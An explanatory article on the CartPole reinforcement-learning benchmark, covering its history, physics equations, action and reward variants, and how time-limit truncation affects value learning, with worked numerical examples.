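# The Cartpole benchmark and what a consistent score of 500 shows

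## The pole-balancing task and where it came from

Cartpole is a simulated control task. A rigid pole is hinged at its bottom to a cart on a short, straight track, and a computer program pushes the cart left or right many times a second to keep the pole from falling. The program fails if the pole tips past a set angle or the cart leaves the track. Researchers have used versions of this task since the 1960s to test programs that learn control by practice, and it is now a common first exercise for students of the subject.

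To balance a broom on a palm, a person moves their hand in the direction the broom leans, to get back underneath it. Cartpole is harder in two ways. The track is short, so the program cannot follow a falling pole indefinitely. And to bring the cart back from the right-hand end, the program must first make the pole lean left by pushing the cart still further right, so a push that briefly looks wrong may be the one that saves the attempt.

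In the standard version, the program must push the cart left or right at every step, always with the same strength. Some variants add "do nothing" as a third choice, but they are different tasks, and a result in one does not automatically carry over to the other. Selfridge, Sutton and Barto noted in a 1985 conference paper, *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, that in their own two-action simulation even a pole that starts perfectly upright and still will soon begin to tip, because some force always acts on the cart.

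### The terms

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from the results of its own actions, without a teacher who supplies the right answers. Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, describe the basic loop, in which a decision maker observes the state of a system, selects an action, receives a payoff one time step later, and observes the new state.

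In today's vocabulary, the decision maker is the *agent* and what it acts on is the *environment*, which in Cartpole is the simulated cart, pole and track. An *observation* is the information the agent receives at each step. In the standard version it consists of four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. An *action* is one push. A *reward* is a number the environment gives the agent after each action, and in standard Cartpole it is one point per time step. An *episode* is one attempt, from a random near-upright start until the agent fails or reaches the time limit of 500 steps. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode, so in standard Cartpole it equals the number of steps taken and cannot exceed 500.

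The last term, *policy*, matters most for interpreting a score. A policy, or controller, is the rule that picks an action from the current observation. If $x_t$ is the state at time step $t$ and $\pi$ is the policy, the action is $a_t = \pi(x_t)$. A learning algorithm is a procedure that produces a policy, usually by adjusting it gradually during training. Policies and learning algorithms are easy to confuse because papers tend to report a policy's score as evidence about the algorithm that produced it. But a person could write a policy by hand, without any learning, and the simulation would score it the same way.

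Learning algorithms often work with a slightly different quantity, the discounted return, which counts distant rewards for less than near ones. Barto, Sutton and Watkins define its expected value for a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $x$ as

$$V^{\pi}(x) = E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_{t+1} \;\middle|\; x_0 = x\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1,$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The function $V^{\pi}$ gives every state a number: how well things will go from here if the agent keeps to this policy. A benchmark score of 500 is the plain, undiscounted sum, but $V^{\pi}$ turns out to be the key to how the early systems learned.

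### From a copied controller to a failure signal

The electrical engineer Bernard Widrow was among the first to use a learning machine to balance a pole. He and F. W. Smith published the chapter "Pattern-Recognizing Control Systems" in a symposium volume in 1964, and Selfridge and colleagues cite it as one of the earlier studies of the problem. According to course slides from Harvey Mudd College, Widrow first trained an Adaline, a single artificial neuron that forms a weighted sum of its inputs, on the example of a controller that already worked. The Adaline received the same four quantities that CartPole agents receive today, and training adjusted its weights until it produced the appropriate force by itself.

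The Adaline learns by imitating a working controller, so the method requires that somebody has already solved the problem. The controller supplies the correct answer at every moment, and any error in the Adaline's output shows up at once.

Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers described a program in 1968, called BOXES, that had to learn which pushes worked without a teacher. Its only feedback came when an attempt ended in failure. The University of New South Wales page *BOXES* calls the algorithm one of the first examples of reinforcement learning. Michie and Chambers divided the range of each of the four continuous variables into a few intervals, and each combination of intervals formed a box, which gave the program its name. For each box, the program recorded how long the pole had stayed up after a push left and after a push right, and it preferred the push with the longer average.

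Selfridge and colleagues later followed Michie and Chambers in dividing up the four variables, and ended with 162 regions, or boxes. The system is always in exactly one region, and the learner must assign an action to each. A policy of this kind is a table with 162 entries, each "left" or "right". There are $2^{162}$ such tables, about $6 \times 10^{48}$, so nobody can find a good one by trying them all. The table is also crude, because the program must push the same way everywhere inside a region, however large the differences within it.

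The hard part is knowing which entries to change. Suppose the pole falls after 300 pushes. The last few probably made no difference, because the pole was already moving too fast for any push to catch it. The mistake may have come fifty steps earlier, in a push that sent the cart toward the end of the track. Most of the 300 pushes were good, but the only failure signal comes at the end and doesn't show which push caused the fall. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Selfridge and colleagues considered the failure-only version of pole balancing "genuinely difficult" for this reason.

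The best-known attack on it is Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*. Their interest in the pole was indirect. They argued that an adaptive element inside a larger network faces a learning problem at least as difficult as this one, so an element that could not learn to balance a pole from a bare failure signal had little prospect of working as a component of a network. Their system had two parts:

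- The Associative Search Element (ASE) held the policy and adjusted it.
- The Adaptive Critic Element (ACE) learned to predict trouble. From the rare failure signal it built up an evaluation of every moment in between, and it passed that evaluation to the ASE.

What the ACE does is easiest to follow with one stored number $V$ per region, an estimate of how well things will go from there. Barto, Sutton and Watkins later analysed a close relative of its learning rule, which belongs to a family that Sutton named temporal-difference algorithms. When the system moves from region $s$ to region $s'$ and receives payoff $r$, the rule in this simple case is

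$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\right],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The bracket compares the old estimate for $s$ with a fresher one, made up of the payoff that has just arrived and the estimate for the region that the system has just entered.

For example, suppose a failure counts as $-1$ and every other step as 0, all estimates start at 0, and $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.95$. The pole falls from region A. There is no next region, so $V(A)$ drops to $-0.5$. In a later attempt, the system moves from region B into region A with the pole still up. The payoff is 0, but $V(B)$ drops to $0.5 \times 0.95 \times (-0.5)$, or about $-0.24$, even though the pole has never fallen from region B. Over many attempts, negative estimates spread backwards from the regions where the pole falls to the regions that lead to them.

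This means the ASE no longer has to wait for a fall. A push that takes the system from a good region to a bad one immediately counts against that choice, and a push that leads out of danger counts in its favour. Selfridge and colleagues describe the same idea as identifying regions "close" to failure and trying to avoid them too, and they trace it to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959. In their simulations, a typical run took about 70 trials before the system kept the pole up for 10,000 steps in a row.

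Barto, Sutton and Watkins report a surprising result of Sutton's, that the critic can do better by learning from its own unfinished guesses than by waiting for the true outcome of each attempt. They report that a target combining a few real payoffs with the current estimate is often closer to the expected return than the return the system actually receives. A single attempt can last long or end early by luck, while the stored estimate draws on many attempts.

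The design, with one part that acts and another that evaluates, remained in use after the pole-balancing experiments and became known as the actor-critic architecture. The 1983 team later recounted the history of their paper in *Looking Back on the Actor-Critic Architecture*.

The 1983 failure signal also affects what a successful learner has learned, because no part of it rewards a vertical pole. For *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, Jervis and Fallside (1992) built a physical version and had the 1983 controller learn on it in real time, to their knowledge for the first time. They wrote that the controller balanced the pendulum "as a by-product of avoiding a cost signal". Any behaviour that avoids the cost earns the same feedback, whether the pole stands almost still or swings back and forth just inside the permitted angle.

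Selfridge and colleagues saw a defect in feedback that registers only failure or its absence. It leads to what Marvin Minsky and Selfridge had earlier named the mesa phenomenon, after the flat-topped hills. Once the learner reaches the plateau, small changes to its policy don't change the score, so it can't tell which changes are improvements. They suggested that the system should first avoid outright failure, then reduce the pole's average lean, then its angular velocity, and finally do all of this with as little work as possible. CartPole-v1, the standard implementation today, includes only the first of these goals. Its reward of one point per step has the opposite sign from the old failure signal, but it also doesn't depend on how well the pole is balanced.

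### From laboratory problem to library entry

In *The Pole Balancing Problem*, Brownlee (2005) called the task a "pseudo-standard benchmark problem" for designing and testing controllers. The "pseudo" seems fair. Widrow's Adaline learned by copying a working controller, BOXES learned only from its failures, and Jervis and Fallside used a physical pendulum with friction. All of them balanced a pole, but these differences make their results hard to compare.

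Software turned the problem into a fixed benchmark. In 2016 OpenAI released Gym, a library of ready-made environments that all exchange data with a learning program in the same way. In *Gymnasium*, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) describe Gym as the field's de facto standard in the years that followed. The Farama Foundation maintains Gym's updated successor, the Gymnasium library, which began as a fork (an independently developed copy of the code).

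Every environment in the library has the same small interface. Calling `reset` puts the environment in an initial state and returns the first observation. Each call to `step` carries out one action and returns the next observation, the reward, and whether the episode has ended. A test of a Cartpole policy runs one or more episodes, each with one call to `reset` and up to 500 calls to `step`. Because the interface is shared, learning algorithms from compatible collections such as Stable Baselines3 or CleanRL can run on Cartpole without special adaptation.

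Gymnasium also identifies each environment by a name and a version number, such as the "v1" in CartPole-v1. By convention, developers raise the number whenever they change how the environment behaves. The previous version, CartPole-v0, stopped each episode at 200 steps, so its maximum score was 200, compared with 500 in CartPole-v1.

Towers and colleagues place Cartpole in a group of four "classic control" environments with fairly simple physics, which they recommend for quick and simple evaluations of new implementations. The simulation takes very little computing time, and if new code cannot learn to balance the pole, the most likely explanation is a bug. For harder tests, the same library has environments with collisions and contact forces, and simulated robots with many joints, which researchers often use as benchmarks for learning with neural networks. Teachers like the task for similar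 reasons. The Harvey Mudd slides use it to compare a controller that an engineer designs by classical methods with one whose parameters a neural network learns.

Some current uses of Cartpole have nothing to do with balancing. Towers and colleagues compared ways of running many copies of an environment, using Cartpole as an example of one that takes almost no computation to simulate. Running each copy in its own process was slower than running the copies one after another, because starting and managing the processes took longer than simulating the physics. A version written specially to update all the copies together, as arrays of numbers, was faster than both.

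Researchers chose pole balancing in 1983 because it was difficult, but people now run it first to check that their code works. A high score still has some of its older prestige. A consistent 500 means that a policy scores 500 in every one of a stated number of test episodes, the best result that CartPole-v1 can record. This suggests that the policy can balance a pole, but the test is limited. Each episode ends after at most 500 steps, a twentieth of the run that Selfridge and colleagues required in 1985, and every episode uses the same pole, starts close to upright and supplies exact readings of all four variables.

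## The state, the actions and the physics of one step

CartPole-v1 describes the cart and pole with four numbers. At each step, a few lines of code compute the next four from the current four and one push. A score of 500 measures how a policy performs under that particular code, so the details matter more than they would for a claim about balancing a pole in general.

### The four variables

The cart's position, $x$, is its distance from the middle of the track, positive to the right. Its velocity, $\dot x$, is the rate at which the position changes. (One dot over a symbol means a rate of change, and two dots mean an acceleration.) The pole's angle, $\theta$, is its tilt from vertical, again positive to the right, in radians; one radian is about 57 degrees. The pole's angular velocity, $\dot\theta$, is the rate at which the tilt changes. The official documentation page, the Farama Foundation's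 *Cart Pole*, gives three ranges:

| Variable | Range at the start | Episode ends beyond | Declared observation range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position $x$ | ±0.05 | ±2.4 | ±4.8 |
| Cart velocity $\dot x$ | ±0.05 | no limit | no limit |
| Pole angle $\theta$ | ±0.05 rad (2.9°) | ±0.209 rad (12°) | ±0.419 rad (24°) |
| Pole angular velocity $\dot\theta$ | ±0.05 | no limit | no limit |

The last two columns are easy to mix up. An episode ends as soon as the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the centre of the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track. The observation range covers the values that a learning program might receive. According to a comment in a copy of the source code at the University of Leoben, the angle range is wider than the failure limit so that the last observation of a failed episode still falls inside it. A tilt of 15 degrees ends the episode even though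 it is within the observation range, which extends to 24 degrees, twice the failure limit.

At the start of each episode, the library draws each of the four numbers separately and uniformly between -0.05 and 0.05. The pole starts tilted by 0.025 rad (1.4 degrees) on average, and always by less than a quarter of the failure angle. The cart starts off-center by at most about 2 percent of the distance from the middle to the end of the track. A standard episode therefore reaches a fast cart, a badly tilted pole or a cart near the edge only if the policy's own pushes lead there.

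### Why four numbers are enough

The code computes the next state using only the current four numbers and the force. Once these are known, earlier steps give no further information about what happens next, which researchers call the Markov property. The code also adds no wind or other random disturbance after the episode begins. A policy with no randomness will therefore repeat an episode exactly if it starts from the same four numbers, so its test episodes vary only because their starting states do.

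If the policy receives only the cart's position and the pole's angle, without their velocities, a reading of $\theta = 0$ could come from a pole swinging through vertical to the right or to the left. The two cases need opposite pushes, but a policy that uses only the current reading must respond the same way to both.

Memory repairs this. At each step, the code moves the pole by its old angular velocity times the step length of 0.02 seconds, so two successive angles give that velocity back:

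$$\dot\theta_t = \frac{\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t}{0.02}.$$

The same division works for the cart. A policy that remembers the previous reading and its own last push can then calculate the current velocities, and in this simulation the answer is exact apart from rounding. A noisy sensor would make it inexact, and dividing by 0.02 would multiply any error in the difference between the two angles by fifty. An error of 0.002 rad would become 0.1 rad/s, twice the largest angular velocity in the start distribution.

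### The equations of motion

The Leoben code contains these constants:

| Constant | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | $g$ | 9.8 |
| Mass of the cart | | 1.0 |
| Mass of the pole | $m$ | 0.1 |
| Total mass | $M$ | 1.1 |
| Half the length of the pole | $l$ | 0.5 |
| Size of the push | $F$ | 10, to the right or left |
| Time step | $\tau$ | 0.02 s |

The values are consistent with SI units, so the simulation amounts to a one-metre, 100-gram pole on a one-kilogram cart. The code calls $l$ `length`, although it is half the pole's length, and this has misled people who wanted to change the pole.

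The physics consists of two applications of Newton's laws. One concerns horizontal forces. The push has to accelerate the cart and the pole together, and the pole's own swinging adds to or subtracts from what is left for the cart:

$$M\ddot x + m l\left(\ddot\theta\cos\theta - \dot\theta^2\sin\theta\right) = F.$$

The other concerns rotation about the hinge. Gravity tips the pole further in the direction it already leans, and an acceleration of the cart tips it the opposite way:

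$$\tfrac{4}{3}\, l\,\ddot\theta = g\sin\theta - \ddot x\cos\theta.$$

Each equation contains both accelerations. Solving the pair gives the two lines that the code evaluates at every step:

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g\sin\theta - \cos\theta\,\dfrac{F + m l\,\dot\theta^2\sin\theta}{M}}{l\left(\dfrac{4}{3} - \dfrac{m\cos^2\theta}{M}\right)}, \qquad \ddot x = \frac{F + m l\left(\dot\theta^2\sin\theta - \ddot\theta\cos\theta\right)}{M}.$$

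Neither $x$ nor $\dot x$ appears on the right-hand side, so the pole falls in the same way regardless of the cart's position or velocity. The position matters only because the track ends, and the velocity matters only because it changes the position.

The policy has one force to control both the cart and the pole. *Cart-pole system* (2010), a set of UC Santa Barbara course notes on robot locomotion, calls such a system underactuated, meaning it has fewer independent forces than directions of movement. The policy can affect the pole only by moving the hinge, so every push that helps the pole also moves the cart.

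The factor 4/3 comes from the moment of inertia of a uniform rod about its end, which is $\tfrac{4}{3}ml^2$, as given in the University of Siena's *Cart-Pendulum Mathematical Model*. This figure already includes the motion of the rod's centre of mass. Green, in *Equations of Motion for the Cart and Pole Control Task*, argues that the factor should be 7/3, but this appears to be a mistake, because Green adds that motion a second time. With 7/3, the tilt would grow about a quarter more slowly.

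Florian (2007), in *Correct Equations for the Dynamics of the Cart-Pole System*, reported that some commonly used formulas were wrong, notably those in the 1983 paper by Barto, Sutton and Anderson, and derived new ones that include friction at the hinge and between the cart and the track. Friction is a plausible source of error because, as Green points out, sliding friction depends on how hard the cart presses on the track, which changes as the pole swings, whereas the 1983 equations use a constant sliding friction.

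CartPole-v1 has no friction, so it doesn't need this correction. With the friction terms at zero, the 1983 equations, as Green reproduces them, reduce to the ones above, which follow from Newton's laws without any approximation. The 1983 paper's list of symbols also gives gravity as -9.8, but its equations need a positive number. Even without friction, the negative sign would make gravity pull the pole towards vertical, and there would be nothing to learn. Green could not establish whether the program behind the 1983 results had the same error. The Leoben code has the positive sign.

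### One step by hand

The accelerations hold for an instant, but the simulation has to move forward by 0.02 seconds. It uses Euler's method, the simplest available, which treats every rate of change as constant during the step:

$$x \leftarrow x + \tau\dot x,\qquad \dot x \leftarrow \dot x + \tau\ddot x,\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \tau\dot\theta,\qquad \dot\theta \leftarrow \dot\theta + \tau\ddot\theta.$$

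All the values on the right are those from the beginning of the step.

Take a pole at rest with a tilt of 0.05 rad to the right, on a cart at rest in the middle of the track, and push right. Here $\sin\theta = 0.04998$ and $\cos\theta = 0.99875$. Gravity contributes $9.8 \times 0.04998 = 0.490$ to the top of the fraction for $\ddot\theta$. The push contributes $0.99875 \times 10/1.1 = 9.080$, with a minus sign. The bottom of the fraction is 0.6213, so

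$$\ddot\theta = \frac{0.490 - 9.080}{0.6213} \approx -13.8\ \text{rad/s}^2.$$

The cart's acceleration is then

$$\ddot x = \frac{10 - 0.05 \times (-13.82) \times 0.99875}{1.1} \approx 9.7\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

After the step, the cart is moving right at 0.19 m/s and the pole is swinging left, back towards vertical, at 0.28 rad/s. The position and the angle haven't changed, because the code updated them with the old velocities, which were zero. The tilt falls to 0.044 rad only on the next step.

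Because of this delay, the push a policy chooses at a given step cannot affect whether that step ends in failure. The new position and angle depend on the velocities at the start of the step, before the push changes them.

If the policy had pushed left instead, the angular acceleration would have been +15.4 rad/s². In either case, gravity contributes only 0.8 rad/s², and the push contributes 14.6 in the direction that it turns the pole. Near vertical, the push is so much stronger than gravity that a single push can overcorrect. In the example, the pole is now swinging left fast enough to pass vertical and fall on the other side unless a later push stops it.

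### How fast a tilt grows

Without any push, a small tilt makes gravity's effect a little larger, which makes the tilt grow faster. For small angles, $\sin\theta$ is close to $\theta$ and $\cos\theta$ is close to 1, and the term with $\dot\theta^2$ is negligible. With $F = 0$, the equation for the pole becomes

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g}{l\left(\frac{4}{3} - \frac{m}{M}\right)}\,\theta = \frac{9.8}{0.6212}\,\theta \approx 15.8\,\theta.$$

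The solutions grow or shrink exponentially at the rate $\lambda = \sqrt{15.8} \approx 3.97$ per second. If the pole starts at rest with tilt $\theta_0$, its tilt after $t$ seconds is $\theta_0\cosh(\lambda t)$. Once the growing part dominates, the tilt doubles about every nine steps and multiplies by $e \approx 2.7$ about every 13 steps, or 0.25 seconds.

In the long run, an angular velocity of $\dot\theta$ leads to the same fall as an extra tilt of $\dot\theta/\lambda$. The largest starting angular velocity, 0.05 rad/s, is equivalent to about 0.013 rad of tilt, so the starting angle usually matters more. A pole that leans right but is swinging left faster than $\lambda\theta$ therefore needs no further push to the right, even though it would seem to need one from its angle alone.

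Euler's method slightly slows the fall. Each step multiplies the growing part of the tilt by $1 + 0.02 \times 3.97 = 1.079$, whereas the exact factor is 1.083, so in the simulation a tilt grows at about 3.8 per second instead of 3.97. The code also contains a semi-implicit update, which moves the cart and pole with their new velocities instead of the old ones. Its calculated growth rate matches the exact one to three figures, but the code uses Euler's method by default.

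Euler's method did much worse than this in Green's tests. He released a pole from horizontal, let it swing freely for 15 seconds, and looked for the longest time step that kept the final error in the angle below 0.01 rad. Euler's method needed steps of 0.0001 seconds, and at 0.01 seconds the pole swung higher and higher, as if it were gaining energy. The fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which samples the accelerations several times within each step, met the same limit with steps of a sixth of a second. But errors accumulate throughout a 15-second free swing, whereas a balancing policy responds to the simulated state 50 times a second. Barto and colleagues compared Euler's method with a more accurate one in 1983 and saw no difference that mattered for their purposes. The method's accuracy hardly matters for a score in CartPole-v1, since the Euler version is the task, but it would matter to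 someone who wanted to use the policy on a real pole.

### A force at every step

CartPole-v1 has two actions. Action 0 pushes the cart left and action 1 pushes it right, each with a force of 10 newtons. One of them acts at every step, so even a balanced pole starts to tip. From upright and at rest, either push changes the pole's angular velocity by 0.29 rad/s and the cart's velocity by 0.20 m/s in a single step. The pole can't stay at rest for two steps in a row anywhere inside the 12-degree limit, because the push always accelerates the pole more than gravity does there.

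To keep the pole up for the whole episode, a policy has to keep choosing pushes based on where the pole is and how it is moving. A simple rule can do this, but a fixed pattern of pushes fails. If a policy always pushes right from an upright, motionless start, the pole passes 12 degrees to the left on the ninth step, after 0.18 seconds. If it alternates right and left, the effects don't quite cancel. The pole tilts by 0.006 rad during the first pair of pushes, and that tilt then grows. By calculation, the pole falls after a little over 30 steps.

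To keep the cart on the track over a full episode, a policy must push left and right almost equally often. Each push adds 0.2 newton-seconds of momentum to the cart and pole together, in the direction of the push. Ten more pushes to the right than to the left leave them moving right at about 1.8 m/s, fast enough to get from the middle of the track to its end in 1.3 seconds.

### Is the push strong enough?

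At exactly 12 degrees and at rest, gravity accelerates the pole outward at 3.3 rad/s². A push towards the side it leans to accelerates it inward at 14.3. The net result is about 11 rad/s² back towards vertical, and at every smaller angle it is greater. The pole's own swinging doesn't weaken this, since the term with $\dot\theta^2$ acts in the same direction as the correcting push. So a 10-newton push opposes the fall, and wins, everywhere inside the limit. For a pole at rest, gravity and the push would be equal only where

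$$\tan\theta = \frac{F}{Mg} = \frac{10}{1.1 \times 9.8} \approx 0.93,$$

which is an angle of about 43 degrees. CartPole-v1 declares failure long before the pole is beyond recovery.

A pole that is falling fast can still cross the limit before a correcting push stops it. According to a calculation with the Euler update, steady correcting pushes can stop a pole that passes through vertical at up to about 2.2 rad/s. At 10 degrees, they can stop it only if it is moving outward at no more than about 0.75 rad/s. A policy therefore has to start correcting early, even though it has more than enough force available.

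The policy also has to reverse its pushes while the pole is still leaning. If the pole starts at rest just inside 12 degrees and the policy keeps pushing the cart towards the lean, the pole is upright after about 0.19 seconds and only 0.17 m of track. But it then passes through vertical at about 2.3 rad/s, slightly too fast for pushes in the other direction to catch it.

The track is the tighter constraint. A single push accelerates the cart at nearly 10 m/s², but the policy can't keep that up without toppling the pole. While the pole holds a steady lean, the rotation equation requires

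$$\ddot x = g\tan\theta,$$

and the cart accelerates in the direction of the lean. At 12 degrees, that is 2.1 m/s², and at a more cautious 5 degrees it is 0.86. With the pole leaning 5 degrees to the left, a cart moving right at 1 m/s needs almost 0.6 m to stop, a quarter of the distance from the middle of the track to its end, and that leaves out the distance it covers while the policy tips the pole into that lean. To hold the lean, the policy mixes its two pushes in unequal proportions. At 12 degrees, about 61 pushes in every 100 would go to the side of the lean.

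### Versions with a third action

The altered code at Leoben keeps the standard equations and changes only the action, so it can be compared directly with the standard task. The policy chooses any number between -1 and 1, and the code multiplies it by 10 newtons, so zero means no push. If the policy could choose only -1, 0 or 1, the task would be the standard one with "do nothing" as a third action.

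With that option, a pole that is exactly upright and still, on a stationary cart, will stay there for as long as the policy does nothing. But the start distribution practically never produces such a state, and a small error grows as described above. From a tilt of 0.05 rad at rest, a policy that does nothing fails on step 28, after 0.56 seconds. If the policy instead pushes right once and then does nothing, the pole swings through vertical and falls to the left after a little over 40 steps. For a motionless pole to last 500 steps without any push, its starting tilt would have to be below about $10^{-17}$ rad.

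The third action allows smaller corrections, although the policy must still keep balancing the pole. With only two actions, the policy must respond to even a tiny error with a full push, then undo most of it with another. With the third, it can push once, wait for the pole to drift back, and push again only when needed. The motion can be smoother, with fewer pushes.

A policy from the two-action task can run in the three-action one without using the extra option, and if everything else is the same, it will make the same pushes and get the same score. But a policy that relies on doing nothing has no equivalent in CartPole-v1. The nearest substitute is to alternate pushes, which leaves a tilt, as the calculation above showed. Results about learning transfer even less well, because an untrained program that picks actions at random leaves the cart alone a third of the time in the three-action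 version and never in CartPole-v1.

In CartPole-v1, action 0 pushes the cart left and action 1 pushes it right. Three-action versions often number their choices left, nothing, right, so action 1 means no push. If a two-action policy runs in such a version without translating its action numbers, it still pushes left correctly but does nothing whenever it chooses to push right.

Most versions with a third action also change the physics. In a well-known example, *Least-Squares Policy Iteration* (Lagoudakis and Parr, 2003) used a pendulum to test a learning algorithm on data from randomly chosen actions. The details here come from the MushroomRL software library's reimplementation, *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.cart_pole*. The three actions are a 50-newton push left, no push, and a 50-newton push right. The cart weighs 8 kg and the pole 2 kg. The policy receives only the pole's angle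 and angular velocity, which are enough because the track has no end. Each decision lasts 0.1 seconds, and an episode fails only when the pole drops below horizontal.

Despite its wide limit, this task is harder than CartPole-v1 in some respects. By calculation from the library's equations, a small tilt grows at a rate of about 5.9 per second, which is about 80 percent between decisions, compared with 8 percent in CartPole-v1. The push is also weaker relative to the weight it moves, and it can reverse a motionless pole only up to about 27 degrees. Beyond that the pole can't be recovered, although the episode continues until it reaches 90 degrees. In CartPole-v1, the episode ends well before the pole becomes unrecoverable.

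The code here adds a random force of up to 10 newtons to every action, including "do nothing". Rest is therefore impossible, as it is in CartPole-v1, where the policy itself always has to push. The noise also reduces the safety margin. The starting tilt can be as large as 22.5 degrees, but a push that the noise has reduced to 40 newtons can turn a motionless pole back toward upright only from a tilt of up to about 22 degrees.

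*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), which introduces DeepMind's bsuite, describes its Cartpole experiment in one line, as a task in which the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. That wording fits a two-action version but doesn't exclude a third action, so anyone who compares results should first count the actions in the code. The scores are also on a different scale. The suite runs the learner for 10,000 episodes and records its regret, the shortfall from the best possible performance, then converts this to a number between 0 and 1, where 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 1 to optimal. Because every training episode counts, a program that learns slowly scores lower even if its final policy never drops the pole. A return of 500 in CartPole-v1 describes a policy after training, and no formula converts between the two scores.

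Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, gave their cart five actions, a large and a small push in each direction and the option to do nothing. They also let the pole tilt up to 36 degrees, which leaves more room for swings than CartPole-v1 does. They compared an agent rewarded only for survival with one that sought as much variety as possible in its future actions. The agent rewarded for survival kept the pole near vertical, while the variety-seeking agent swung it from side to side across a wide range of angles without letting it fall.

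In another of their experiments, the chosen push failed at random when the cart was on the right half of the track, and no force acted for that step. With this fault, a policy can encounter a step without force even if "do nothing" is not among its actions. The same fault in CartPole-v1 would expose a two-action policy to such steps, which never occur in the standard task.

Cartpole has both discrete versions and fully continuous ones, in which the policy sets the strength of each push. The 2023 International Planning Competition's *Cart Pole Control* listed both kinds under one name, with the same task description. Along with the name "Cartpole" and a score, the reader therefore needs to know which forces the policy could choose from, how long each one lasted, and how far the pole could lean before the episode ended.

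## The reward and the 500-step limit

According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, CartPole-v1 gives one point for every step, including the one on which the pole tips too far or the cart leaves the track. A policy that fails on its 37th push therefore scores 37. The maximum score is 500 because each episode is cut off after 500 steps, so a policy that was about to fail at that point gets the same score as one that could have continued for much longer.

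Because the failing step also earns a point, a policy that fails exactly on step 500 still scores 500. This is rare, but anyone who needs to rule it out has to check the library's separate failure signal.

Gymnasium also offers the older reward scheme as an option called `sutton_barto_reward`. The failing step gets a reward of -1 and every other step gets 0, so a perfect return is 0. A policy that fails on step 20 and one that fails on step 499 both score -1. The average return over many episodes is therefore the fraction that failed, with a minus sign. Under the default reward, the average depends on both how often a policy fails and how soon. An average of 490 could mean that every episode ended at step 490, or that one in fifty ended almost immediately and the rest reached step 500.

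For a learner that discounts future rewards, the two schemes are nearly equivalent. If an episode fails on step $T$, the discounted returns are

$$G_{\text{default}} = 1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad G_{\text{older}} = -\gamma^{T-1},$$

and so

$$G_{\text{default}} = \frac{1 + \gamma\, G_{\text{older}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Without a time limit, a discounting learner's return from a point per step rises whenever its return from the 1983 failure signal does. Both schemes therefore rank all policies in the same order, and the point per step gives the learner no information that the failure signal lacked. With a time limit, whether the rankings match depends on how the learner treats the last step.

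### Running out of time is not failing

An episode can end by termination, when the pole or cart goes out of bounds, or by truncation, when time runs out with the pole still up. The library resets the environment in both cases, but the two events mean different things for a learner.

The temporal-difference rule described earlier moves the estimate $V(s)$ towards a target made up of the latest reward and the estimate for the next state. Researchers call this use of one estimate to improve another bootstrapping. After a failure there is no future to estimate, so the target is the reward alone. After a truncation the pole would have stayed up for at least a little longer, and the learner just doesn't get to see it. The correct target is

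$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode terminated,}\\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit.}\end{cases}$$

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed what happens when a learner uses the first line in both cases. A calculation for Cartpole shows the size of the error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that never fails has a true value of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ in every state. On step 500, the mistaken rule gives a target of 1. The observation doesn't include the time, so the learner can't distinguish this state from the same state on step 100, where the target was about 100, and it averages the two. If the policy is equally likely to be in a given state at any step, that state appears to end the episode one time in 500, and the estimate settles at

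$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.998} \approx 83.$$

With $\gamma = 0.999$, the estimate settles at about 334, when the true value is 1,000.

Pardo and colleagues saw this averaging in InvertedPendulum, a close relative of Cartpole with a continuous force and a limit of 1,000 steps. A learner that also received the remaining time correctly learned that the expected return shrinks as the end approaches, while the standard learner learned a single average value. The conflict between targets also gets worse as a policy improves, because a better policy reaches the time limit more often. In several of Pardo and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, the standard learner kept pace at first and then levelled off.

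An estimate that is too low by the same amount everywhere does little harm, because the learner only needs to know which action is better. The mistake does harm when it hides a difference between states. Suppose one episode reaches step 500 with the cart in the middle of the track, and another reaches it with the cart near the edge and 100 steps from leaving the track. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the correct targets for the last step are about 100 and 64. The mistaken rule gives 1 for both, so the learner loses a reason to keep the cart away from the edge. The correct rule helps only if the learner already has a reasonable estimate for carts near the edge. Pardo and colleagues make the same general point and recommend varied starting states so that the learner sees enough of the task.

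The mistake was common. Older versions of Gym returned a single signal, `done`, for both kinds of ending, and put the reason in a separate field that many programmers didn't know about. On 21 July 2022, the Farama Foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN, or deep Q-network, is a widely used learning algorithm) and found that only one handled the time limit correctly. Since version 0.26, Gym has returned two signals, `terminated` and `truncated`. The developers rejected designs that would have let old programs keep running, because those programs would have kept making the mistake unnoticed.

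A policy's score of 500 is still valid if its learner had this bug, since the simulation counts steps the same way however the policy was trained. But when two learning algorithms differ in how quickly they reach 500, the bug may account for part of the difference.

In some tasks, the time limit is part of the problem. The policy should then know how much time is left, and reaching the limit counts as a termination. Pardo and colleagues gave this information to a learner in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward, with a limit of 300 steps. The policy learned to throw the robot forward just before the end. This gained some distance, but the robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

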